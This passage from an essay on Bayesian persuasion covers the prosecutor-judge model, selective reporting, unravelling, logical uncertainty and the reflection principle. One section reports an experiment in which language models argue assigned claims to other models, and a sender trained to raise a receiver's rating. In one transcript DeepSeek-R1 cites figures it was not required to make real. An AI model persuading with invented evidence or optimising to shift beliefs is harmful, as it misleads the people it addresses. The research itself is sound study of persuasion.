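The judge can't use this foresight to skip the investigation, because there is still a 0.4 chance that the result clears the defendant.

### Does this count as manipulation?

The prosecutor doesn't deceive the judge, who correctly believes that half of the people she convicts are guilty. The judge also does no worse than she would with no investigation, because free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of someone who responds to it rationally.

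The judge is right no more often with the prosecutor's investigation than with none. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right 70 times out of 100. With the prosecutor's, she is right about the 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. His investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. It benefits only him, though a full investigation would have made her right every time.

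The 30 innocent people she convicts are much worse off. The result about free evidence covers only the payoff of the person making the decision.

Raising the judge's threshold for conviction above 0.5 would protect innocent defendants, but she would still gain nothing from the investigation. Suppose she thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicted only at 0.9. The prosecutor's best investigation would then get about 33 convictions, about 3.3 of them wrongful. By her own weighting, those wrongful convictions are exactly as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals she would have made without the investigation.

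A judge who thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad would gain a lot, however, if she could bind herself to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. She would then be right about 97 times out of 100. The prosecutor gives her only as much information as she needs to convict, so she gets more information by committing to a higher standard than she would otherwise use.

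This counts as manipulation if it is enough to control what someone learns so that she serves your ends and gains nothing herself, but not if manipulation has to involve deceiving people or getting around their reasoning. Either way, the judge has no reason to ignore the report, because her complaint is about the tests the prosecutor chose not to run.

### What if the prosecutor can say anything?

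So far we have assumed that the prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic for courts, because in *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. It is also realistic for drug trials, because their designers have to register them in advance. The outcome would be the same even if the prosecutor could keep some results to himself, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he tells her.

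Now suppose he privately learns whether the defendant is guilty and can say whatever he likes without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model of it in 1982. If any statement led the judge to convict, the prosecutor would make it about every defendant. It would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, her credence would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit. Because he is free to lie, he loses all 60 convictions, while the judge is still right 70 times out of 100.

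Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and listener want similar things. Even then, commitment can benefit both of them, and Kamenica cites a proof that it does in a standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* has an in-between example, in which a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, and firms can't tell which they are reading. Suppose the prosecutor sometimes gets a chance to replace the laboratory's report with his own. If the chance is 3/7 or less, he can still get 60 convictions by ordering a stricter test, so that real and fake flags together fall on no more than 3 in 7 innocent people. If the chance is any higher, the fake flags alone fall on too many innocent people, the judge stops believing flags, and the prosecutor gets no convictions. Kamenica reports that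 such models typically have a sudden drop like this at some level of credibility.

### A defence lawyer who can order tests

Suppose that a defence lawyer, who wants an acquittal whatever the truth, can also order tests, and that the judge sees all the results. If the prosecutor runs his favourite investigation, a flag leaves the judge's credence in guilt at exactly 0.5. The defence can then order a further test that proves about 2% of the flagged defendants guilty and lowers her credence for the rest to 0.49, so she acquits the rest. The prosecutor now wants more tests of his own, and one side or the other will keep ordering them until the judge knows the truth. She then convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits everyone else.

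Kamenica and Gentzkow's later work gives a general rule for the equilibria of such contests. At every credence the judge might end up with, each side's payoff graph must touch its own concave envelope. The prosecutor's graph touches at 0 and from 0.5 upwards. The defence lawyer's touches everywhere below 0.5 and at 1. The only credences where both graphs touch their envelopes are 0 and 1.

This assumes that each side can order any test it likes, including one that builds on the other side's results. Competition then never gives the judge strictly less information than collusion would, whatever the two sides want. Kamenica notes that without some assumption of this kind, competition sometimes can give her less. For example, two lawyers who can each run only a few fixed tests may tell the judge less than they would if they worked together.

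### Judges who don't follow Bayes' rule

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that a judge who makes systematic mistakes in reasoning may be easier or harder to steer, depending on the mistake. A speaker does best with a listener who believes whatever he suggests and worst with one who never updates. The paper covers a large class of updating rules in which the listener's posterior is a fixed distortion of the correct one. The envelope method still works for these rules, once you redraw the graph to show what the listener does at her distorted credence. But hardly any two of the rules can be ranked in general. Bayes' rule, for example, makes listeners easier to exploit than a rival rule in some situations and harder in others.

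Suppose the judge moves only half as far as she should. To get her to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a flag that would take a Bayesian to 0.7, so he can flag only about 13 innocent people. She convicts 43 defendants and is right 87 times out of 100, much better than the perfect reasoner. Moving too little has the same effect as setting a higher threshold for conviction. De Clippel and Zhang find something similar: a customer who updates with a bias against a product may do better on average because the seller has to tell her more. But if the judge moved less than two sevenths of the way, even proof of guilt wouldn't get her to 0.5, and she would go back to acquitting everyone.

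The judge might instead count the same evidence more than once. If the prosecutor puts one laboratory result into two reports and she treats them as independent, he can flag 46 innocent people and still raise her probability that a flagged defendant is guilty to 0.5. She is then right about only 54 defendants out of 100, so she would do better to ignore him. The result that free evidence does no harm doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't respond to the evidence rationally. The table gives the results for 100 defendants when the prosecutor designs his best investigation for each judge.

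| Judge | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts | Average credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 30 | 60 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Moves half as far as she should | 13 | 43 | 87 | 0.30 |
| Counts one result twice | 46 | 76 | 54 | 0.38 |
| Counts one result ten times | 64 | 94 | 36 | 0.47 |

The prosecutor can shift both the verdicts and the average credence of the judges who double-count. The sluggish judge's average credence stays at 0.3 even though she breaks Bayes' rule every time.

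### Language models as speaker and listener

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this framework to measure how persuasive language models are. One model, the sender, argued for a claim that the researchers assigned to it. Another, the receiver, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after. The receiver's instructions described it as a Bayesian who understands that the sender wants to influence it. The claims came from four collections of human arguments, including the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. (The main text puts the number of test cases at 475 and an appendix puts it at 375.)

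The main receiver was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The table shows how much four of the seven senders, all models from 2024 or early 2025, raised its rating on average.

| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.42 |

A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved another small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. Cheng and You also trained a still smaller Llama model by rewarding it for raising the receiver's rating. Training increased the gain it produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38, and also made it more persuasive with Mistral-7B, which it hadn't trained against.

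Forty-five people read 149 transcripts to check whether the receiver was a sensible stand-in for a rational listener. They thought its rating had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rating moved by the right amount. The judge who counts one result twice also moves in a reasonable direction, but too far.

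Unlike the prosecutor, the sender in the experiment doesn't commit to anything and can write any argument. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 cites exact sentencing figures and a university study, but its instructions don't require them to be real.

The gains also look too large for a Bayesian receiver. If the seven ratings divide the range of credence into equal steps, the prosecutor's graph is a staircase, and its concave envelope is always less than one step above it. So no investigation could raise a Bayesian's expected rating by a whole point, but DeepSeek-R1 raised Llama's by 1.27 points on average. The most likely explanations are that Llama's first ratings were badly calibrated or that it gave one-sided arguments too much weight.

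## An advocate who reports only the favourable evidence

The prosecutor had to report whatever his investigation found, but many advocates already know the facts and can choose which ones to mention. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are more common on boxes that contain diamonds.

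The buyer can't inspect the box herself. The stamp is genuine evidence, so it seems she has to become more confident that there is a diamond. But if the arguer has enough features to pick from, he will nearly always find some that favour a diamond, so it looks as though he could make her believe anything without lying.

Yudkowsky answers that she should update on the fact that this speaker, who picks his facts in a certain way, chose to mention the stamp. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to have a 2/3 chance of heads or a 2/3 chance of tails. Someone tosses it ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. Almost any level of confidence that the coin favours heads could be right, depending on how the speaker chose those three tosses.

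| How the speaker chose what to report | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| He decided before tossing to report tosses 4, 6 and 9 | 0.89 |
| He names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 0.59 |
| He names every head | 0.06 |

The last figure is so low because his leaving out the other seven tosses shows that they were all tails.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, she should switch to door 3. If he would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, she should keep door 1.

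### What one favourable report is worth

Suppose the buyer is 0.5 confident that the box holds a diamond. The stamp, weight and lock are each favourable with probability 2/3 if there is a diamond and 1/3 if there isn't, independently of the others. The arguer knows all three features and reports a favourable one, chosen at random. If none is favourable, he says nothing.

He will have something to report 26 times out of 27 if the box contains a diamond, and 19 times out of 27 if it is empty. A report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 26/19, or about 1.4, and raises her credence only to 0.58. Silence is eight times as likely if the box is empty, so it lowers her credence to 0.11.

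A more trusting buyer treats the report as if she had checked that feature herself, and draws no conclusion if he stays silent. Her credence goes to 0.67 after a report and otherwise stays the same.

| | After a report (chance 5/6) | After silence (chance 1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for selection | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Takes reports at face value | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The first buyer's expected shift is zero, as the theorem requires. The second buyer's credence will rise by 14 points on average, and anyone who knows her habits can predict this. Nearly half of the rise comes from her ignoring the arguer's silence, so her credence would still rise on average if she learned only to discount what he says.

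The value of a report also depends on how many features he had to choose from. With ten features instead of three, one favourable report should raise her credence only to 0.504, because he would almost certainly have found one anyway. Silence would lower it to 0.001. She may not know how many features he looked at, in which case she also needs credences about that number.

### Why silence should give the advocate away

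Now suppose the arguer has a certificate that lists all three features, and he can either show it or withhold it. He can't forge it, and the buyer knows he has it. If all three features are favourable, seeing the certificate would raise her credence to 0.89. Two favourable features would raise it to 0.67, one would lower it to 0.33, and none would lower it to 0.11.

Suppose she at first treats a hidden certificate as uninformative and stays at 0.5. He will then show it if it lists two or three favourable features and hide it otherwise. Once she realises this, a hidden certificate should lower her credence to 0.26, the correct value for a box with at most one favourable feature. But then, if the certificate lists exactly one, he does better to show it and leave her at 0.33. He now has a reason to hide it only if it lists none, so hiding it lowers her credence to 0.11. He ends up revealing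 everything, even though he would often prefer not to.

In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman who earns commission has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, there is an equilibrium in which she assumes that he withholds only very bad news, and his best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this result unravelling. Sanford Grossman published another version of it in 1981, in an article on warranties.

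The prosecutor benefited from committing to an investigation before he knew what he would find. The salesman can't commit to anything, so a sceptical buyer can learn the whole truth from him.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling can fail if the buyer isn't sure how much the seller knows. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the seller never got a certificate, and he can't prove that he didn't. If he shows nothing, the buyer's credence should fall only to 0.42. A seller whose certificate lists one favourable feature will therefore hide it, because showing it would lower her credence to 0.33. The buyer still makes no mistake on average, but she learns less. A witness who says "I don't remember" benefits from the same uncertainty.

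It can also fail because people don't reason this way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders hadn't disclosed unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

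Someone who treats silence as neutral is easy to exploit. If the buyer stays at 0.5 whenever she sees no certificate, the arguer will hide the certificate half the time, and the buyer's credence will average 0.62. The conclusion of a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure is that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

### When a favourable fact lowers your credence

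So far the arguer has picked at random among the favourable features. Suppose instead that he goes through the stamp, the weight and the lock in that order and mentions the first one that is favourable. If he mentions the lock, the buyer can infer that the stamp and the weight are both unfavourable. Her credence that there is a diamond should then fall from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the lock by itself is good evidence for one.

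The weak evidence effect occurs when people become less confident in a claim after hearing weak evidence for it. For example, a juror might become less sure of a defendant's guilt after the prosecution calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), tested whether this happens because people expect advocates to lead with their best evidence.

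"A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect" introduces a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. Each contestant must show the judge exactly one stick. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length of the five sticks is more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that it is less. The judge knows which verdict each contestant wants.

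Suppose the contestant who wants "long" shows a 6-inch stick. If he chose it at random, it is weak evidence that the average is above 5. If he chose the longest stick he had, the others are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is very unlikely to be above 5. The table shows the right credence in each case if every stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches. Before seeing a stick, the judge's credence should be 0.47 rather than 0.5, because the average might be exactly 5.

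| Stick shown | If he chose it at random | If he chose his longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

If she thinks he is showing her his longest stick, only a 9-inch stick should make her more confident.

The experiment had 723 participants, after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. Participants first saw an example set of sticks and predicted which one each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge and gave their opinion on a slider from 0 to 100. Two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one (6 inches from the "long" contestant, or 4 inches from the "short" one), their opinion moved against the contestant who showed it, to an average of 34.7. The other third, who didn't expect the strongest stick first, averaged 50.1,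 so the weak stick hardly changed their opinion.

On a rival theory, people compare an argument with some minimum acceptable strength and count it as negative if it falls short. That could produce the effect, but it doesn't explain why the effect would depend on what someone expects a contestant to do. Barnett and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the data, and a model that let listeners differ in what they expected did best, though not by much. Its score for predicting new data was −9.2, against −6.7 for the next-best model (lower is better), with standard errors of about 9 on both.

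The difference between the two groups is better evidence. But the researchers didn't control what people expected, so the third of participants who expected weaker sticks may have differed in other ways, such as paying less attention. Everyone also played the contestant's part first, which may have prompted them to think about strategy. Even those who expected the strongest stick changed their beliefs much less than they should have according to the table, possibly because they thought contestants tend to show strong sticks but don't always show the strongest.

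Faint praise works in a similar way. If a referee who knows James well writes only that he has very good handwriting, you will probably think less of James. But if the referee has only ever seen a letter from him, the same praise shouldn't lower your opinion. A sophisticated advocate might hold back his strongest argument to look neutral. Barnett and colleagues suggest that some of the participants who expected weaker sticks were reasoning this way.

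### Comparing the case with the one you expected

Demski's rule in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* is to estimate how convincing the case will look, given how selective the speaker is, and then update on the difference between that estimate and what you hear. You should become more confident if a clever arguer makes a better case than you expected, and less confident if he makes a worse one, even if everything he said would have looked favourable on its own.

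Before Demski reached this rule, he made a different mistake for some time. He ignored a clever arguer's arguments and asked only why the arguer had chosen that conclusion. This policy has absurd results, such as ignoring a valid mathematical proof because the person who found it had never looked for a proof of the opposite. If you can check a proof, it doesn't matter why someone looked for it.

Yudkowsky similarly warns in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any argument you dislike. If an argument annoys you, you probably care about the subject and already know the best points on your own side. In that case, you have no reason to suppose the speaker is hiding further facts in your favour. But someone new to a subject who has heard only one side should be much more careful.

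The buyer could also listen to an opponent. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers on opposite sides are almost as good as one curious inquirer, as long as the question has only two sides. How much she learns from them depends on how much each gets to say. If a rival arguer reports one unfavourable feature of the box whenever there is one, then two times out of three she will hear one point from each side and her probability will return to 0.5. She won't know whether one or two of the three features were favourable. If both arguers can continue until they run out of features to report, she learns all three.

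Caplan thinks a bad argument from a brilliant friend should lower your confidence in its conclusion. Not everyone agrees. You can find bad arguments for anything, including things that are true, so hearing one might seem to be no reason to change your mind. *Updating on Bad Arguments* answers this objection with the case of someone who is 0.1 confident that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. Her clever friend Richard disagrees, and she thinks there is a fair chance that he will make a good case. He turns out to have only irrelevant evidence. Since a good case would have raised her confidence, a bad one has to lower it.

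This shows which way her confidence should move, but not how far. Suppose Richard is the world expert, and she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he will have a good argument if the claim is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. A bad argument should then lower her confidence in the claim from 0.1 to about 0.03. If he is a layman and the chances are 0.1 and 0.08, it should lower her confidence only to 0.098, so the view that a bad argument should leave her confidence unchanged is nearly right about most casual conversations.

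A reader of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* objected that if the clever arguer knows that bad arguments count against a box, he can argue badly for the wrong box on purpose. He can fool a buyer who hasn't thought of this. But if she knows how often sellers try it, she will treat a weak case as less informative, and the expected change in her belief will be zero again.

Demski points out that someone can have good grounds for a belief without being able to put them into words, so it is also a mistake to assume that anyone who can't give a reason must be wrong. If you trust the person, their failure to produce an argument may be only weak evidence against the belief. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would be to have an argument ready if they were right.

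### Arguments that bring no new facts

The stamp on the box gave the buyer new information. Many arguments give the listener no new information of that kind and only show her what follows from things she already believes. Standard probability theory can't model this, because it requires an agent to give every logical truth a credence of 1. Such an agent, whom philosophers call logically omniscient, already sees every consequence of her beliefs. Her expected shift from hearing a proof would be zero only because no proof could ever change her beliefs.

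For everyone else, a purely logical argument can make a large difference. Suppose a councillor is 0.5 confident that a planned bridge will pay for itself within ten years. She knows it will cost €146 million to build and the toll will be €2. An opponent of the bridge points out that it would need at least 20,000 crossings a day to recover the construction cost alone. She had never done the division. Until then, she had thought there was only a 0.5 chance of that much traffic even if the bridge did pay for itself.

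She had therefore given a credence of 0.25 to the impossible outcome that the bridge would pay for itself with less traffic than that. If she rules this out and keeps the rest of her credences in proportion, her credence that the bridge will pay for itself falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Given her earlier credences, there was a 0.75 chance that it would fall to 0.33 and a 0.25 chance that it would rise to 1, so her expected credence was still 0.5. But her opponent had done the division, so he knew that her credence could only fall.

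He also chose which consequence to show her. If he shows her another that she thinks is only 50% likely given that the bridge pays for itself, her credence will fall to 0.2, and a third will lower it to 0.11. A supporter could raise it again by showing her surprising consequences of the bridge not paying for itself. Researchers on logical uncertainty use the word "troll" for someone who moves another's credence by choosing which consequences to show.

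The buyer's remedy also works here. A determined opponent could probably find surprising consequences of the bridge's success whether or not the bridge would succeed, so the councillor should ask how much more likely he would be to find one this surprising if it were going to fail. To answer that, she needs a model of how he searches.

### Why it is hard to model an honest speaker

Demski has proved that there are limits to how well any listener can do this, even if the speaker never says anything false. The theorem concerns someone listening to a speaker who makes one statement after another, and it shows that she can't meet all four of these conditions:

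1. A computer program could calculate her credences.
2. She gives some probability to every computable rule that the speaker might be using to produce his statements.
3. She believes that he is honest, so if she learns that he has claimed something, her credence in it is 1.
4. Her credences in a statement and in its negation never add up to more than 1.

To see why, suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The second condition means she gives this possibility some probability from the start. After hearing enough theorems, she can become more than 0.5 confident that he is doing this. She is then more than 0.5 confident, for any given theorem, that he will eventually claim it. Since she thinks he is honest, she must already be more than 0.5 confident that the theorem is true.

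By the fourth condition, she is less than 0.5 confident in the negation of every theorem. So a program that calculated her credences could separate the statements that the axioms prove from those they refute, by checking whether her credence in each was above 0.5. Logicians have shown that no program can separate the two.

The speaker's rule in this example is simple, and the listener may be able to predict his next statement. But believing that he follows the rule commits her to opinions about everything he will ever say, and no computable listener can work them all out.

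One reader asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about what the theorems are. She might think that the speaker is listing theorems and still give only a 0.01 chance that he will claim a particular one. Demski replied that Bayesian credences don't allow this. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will make a claim, a listener who is more than 0.5 confident in the hypothesis must be more than 0.5 confident that he will make the claim, even if she hasn't worked out the implication.

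The same reader also thought the result had little to do with selected evidence. In this reader's view, the problem comes from requiring the agent to believe now whatever the speaker will eventually say, which no limited reasoner can do. A second reader replied that no single requirement is a problem and that the contradiction arises only when you combine the requirements.

Demski partly conceded the point about selection, and said the result came from puzzling over selected evidence. He said that, as research, it would be better presented as a negative result about a prior Sam Eisenstat had designed to resist trolls, because it limits how much such a prior could learn. That seems right. The theorem doesn't show that selection is especially confusing, since the speaker in the proof says everything his rule tells him to say. But it does mean that a real listener can only approximately follow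 the advice to condition on the speaker's method, even when the speaker is honest and predictable.

### A version of the theorem for limited reasoners

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proved that something like a zero expected shift holds for an idealized reasoner that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. This reasoner, which they call a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it does more computation.

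"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A statement with probability 0.4 costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount of money. The paper also shows that a computer program can meet this standard, although the program it describes is far too slow to use.

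*Logical Induction* includes a theorem called "no expected net update", which states that the probability a logical inductor gives a statement today roughly equals the probability it expects to give it on a chosen later day, with the gap shrinking to zero over time. Otherwise, as in the financial markets discussed earlier, a trader could exploit prices that kept rising in the same predictable way. The paper also proves an approximate version of the reflection principle, under which the reasoner trusts its own later probabilities.

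The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't rule out a foreseeable shift on any particular day. It also applies only to the reasoner's own expectations. Someone with more computing power may already know the result of a calculation and so predict which way the reasoner's beliefs will shift, as the councillor's opponent could once he had done the division.

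## A listener who foresees that her judgment will be distorted

A logical inductor has good reason to trust its later probabilities, since it will have done more computation, but people sometimes expect their judgment to get worse. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what the sirens' song does to sailors. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while he hears the song, that it would bring him peace and happiness. If he followed the reflection principle, he would already want to steer for the rocks.

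*Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen 1991) criticizes the reflection principle. Christensen's best-known counterexample involves a drug called LSQ, which makes anyone who takes it 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you learn that you are about to take LSQ, the principle requires you to be 0.99 confident now that you can fly, even though taking a pill is no evidence that you can.

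Forgetting causes the same problem. In an example from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and can see it on your plate. You expect to forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you expect your credence that you had spaghetti tonight to fall to 0.1. That expectation gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating spaghetti.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one, from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin and take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains if it lands heads, or by sea if it lands tails. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and he sees mountains all around him. He knows that once he arrives he will be only 0.5 confident that he came this way, because he would have the same memories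 either way. Although nobody will tamper with his memory, he will lose a belief that he should hold now.

Another example, from Patrick Maher, is closer to ordinary persuasion. You are 0.9 confident that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that once he tells you the result, you will be certain that he knows it.

A rational agent shouldn't resist every change of mind she foresees, though. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Briggs argues that the scientist should already be doubtful, because she expects true evidence to change her mind and expects to respond to it properly.

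### Can a bookmaker exploit you?

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument for reflection used bets. Suppose a guest thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her host has put LSQ in her drink. She is 0.01 confident that she can fly, whether or not he has. A bookmaker offers her two bets now and may offer a third later.

1. He buys a ticket from her for 1 cent. She must pay him $1 if she can fly. The sale is void unless she becomes 0.99 confident that she can.
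2. They bet 49 cents each on whether she will become that confident, and she wins if she does.
3. If she does, he sells her a ticket for 99 cents that pays her $1 if she can fly.

She thinks each bet is fair when she makes it, but she loses 49 cents whatever happens.

| | Tickets | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She becomes confident that she can fly | −98 cents | +49 cents | −49 cents |
| She doesn't | 0 | −49 cents | −49 cents |

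In general, let r be a credence she might have later, d the chance that she will have it, and n her present credence on the supposition that she will. The bookmaker can guarantee himself a win of d × (r − n) if r is larger than n, and he reverses the bets if n is larger. Reflection requires n to equal r, in which case he can't guarantee a win this way.

Christensen replied that it is a fault to hold inconsistent beliefs at one time, but that someone who believes something on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday may be reasonable on both days, just as two people who disagree may both be reasonable. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because the earlier and later beliefs of someone who reasons and plans well should fit together better than the beliefs of two strangers. Christensen's reply would also undermine the similar betting argument for conditionalization, which Briggs wants to keep.

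On Briggs's view, the guest has coherent beliefs but doubts that they will stay coherent. Suppose the guest hasn't drunk any LSQ, so she never makes the third bet. If she had drunk it, the first two bets alone would have won her 50 cents, as long as she couldn't fly. For Briggs, bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose money in every possible situation, including those in which the person's beliefs are different.

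In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla follows Mahtani in rejecting Briggs's test because it condemns people who violate a slightly weaker principle that is just as implausible as reflection. His own objection is that the bookmaker may not know the guest's credences. If she has drunk LSQ and he doesn't notice, he won't offer the third bet, and she will again win 50 cents as long as she can't fly, so her loss isn't guaranteed. But a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone who plans to update in any way other than conditionalization, even if they are both mistaken about the evidence. If she conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability, he can't guarantee a profit, whether or not she satisfies reflection.

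A bookmaker who could usually tell when the guest had drunk LSQ would still expect to make money from her. That gives the guest a reason to avoid bookmakers this evening, but not to change her mind about flying. Her mistake would be to pay 99 cents for the second ticket.

Huttegger defends the betting argument as a way to diagnose a problem. The bets show that someone who violates reflection can't also think that she will update rationally. They don't settle what she should do about it, and sometimes the best response is to do nothing. Forgetting your dinners is a small failure of rationality, but it may be better than making the effort to remember them all.

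### Is a distorted belief really your own?

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) no longer relies on bets to defend reflection. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. Anyone who reads the forecaster's manual can work out that his morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is flawed even if nobody bets on it. Van Fraassen therefore proposes that your present opinion should lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to have. For people with precise credences, he derives the 1984 principle by applying this requirement to all their estimates, including what they expect a bet to pay.

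Ulysses still seems to be a counterexample, and van Fraassen answers with a dilemma. If Ulysses will be able to manage his own opinions, he should commit now to changing them only for good reasons. If he won't be able to, whatever he says while the sirens sing won't express his opinion, any more than words he mumbles in his sleep would.

Van Fraassen also imagines a scientist whose team discovers that materialism, the philosophical view, is due to a dietary deficiency. She isn't a materialist, but she learns that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should reply that, now that she knows, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. He compares her to people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt. If their chilblains get worse, they wait for stronger pain before predicting rain.

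Forgetting doesn't worry him much either. He says that a year from now he should have no definite opinion about whether he had a croissant on a particular morning, rather than a low credence that he did. Having no definite opinion then is compatible with being sure today that he had one.

This defence is most convincing for extreme cases such as sleep and torture. Van Fraassen admits there are cases in between, such as a diner who feels sure he can drive home after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy. Most people who have fallen for a skilled talker are in between too. They defend their new belief, act on it and think of it as their own. If you know that three people in ten give in to a certain salesman, promising yourself to be careful doesn't entitle you to assume you won't be one of them.

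In *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle*, Beardman (2013) agrees with the general view that imperfect reasoners needn't treat their future selves as authorities, but she defends reflection as a principle about what it means to avow a belief. Neither defence specifies how far a listener should discount a credence that she expects to be partly distorted.

### How much to discount a later belief

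Briggs's answer begins with a restricted version of reflection. Under Qualified Reflection, you should follow reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize on what you learn and that everything you learn will be true. Qualified Reflection follows from the laws of probability if you also know your present credences, have a complete list of what you might learn, and are sure that conditionalization is the right way to update.

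LSQ can violate either condition. If it makes you more confident than your evidence warrants, you won't be conditionalizing. If it instead makes you hear God announce from the clouds that you can fly, you might conditionalize perfectly on this evidence, but the evidence would be false.

Few people are certain that they will meet both conditions. For everyone else, Briggs offers a formula called Distorted Reflection:

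P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is how far you expect r to be above the credence that your evidence will support if your credence turns out to be r. You calculate it by subtracting from r the credence that each possible piece of evidence would really support, then averaging the differences, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is if your credence turns out to be r. Dᵣ is negative if you expect to be underconfident.

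In Persi's case, if he reports heads, you will become certain that the coin landed heads. Your credence should be 0.95, because there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he guessed correctly. So Dᵣ is 0.05. For LSQ, Dᵣ is usually the whole difference between 0.99 and your present credence. Finding out that you will become convinced that you can fly should then leave your credence unchanged.

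The formula holds whenever the probabilities in it have definite values, even if you aren't sure you will stay rational. But it is only a consequence of the laws of probability, so it doesn't determine what your evidence would support. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem because it breaks a difficult estimate into easier ones.

Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, argue that reflection is less counterintuitive than it looks. They describe a man called Rational Joe, who knows that he sometimes overrates his evidence and sometimes underrates it, but still satisfies reflection because he expects these errors to cancel out. A listener facing a skilled persuader usually has no reason to expect that her errors will cancel out.

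### Dinner with a promoter

Suppose a saver is 0.2 confident that a vineyard scheme is sound, and she is about to have dinner with its promoter. There is a 0.3 chance that he will use flattery, time pressure and a lot of wine to leave her 0.9 confident, and he is equally likely to do this whether or not the scheme is sound. Otherwise they will have a fair discussion, which she expects to leave her at 0.2 on average. Her expected credence after dinner is

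0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

This is 0.21 more than her present credence. A fair discussion would leave her credence unchanged on average, so the whole difference comes from the 0.3 chance that he will push her credence up by 0.7. Because the difference is expected distortion, it gives her no evidence about vineyards.

If she raised her credence to 0.41 now, to match the credence she expects to have after dinner, the two still wouldn't match. A fair discussion would then leave her at 0.41 on average, so her expected credence after dinner would rise to 0.56. If she moved to 0.56, it would rise to 0.66. The two would match only at 0.9, so she would have to adopt the credence the promoter wants before he had said anything.

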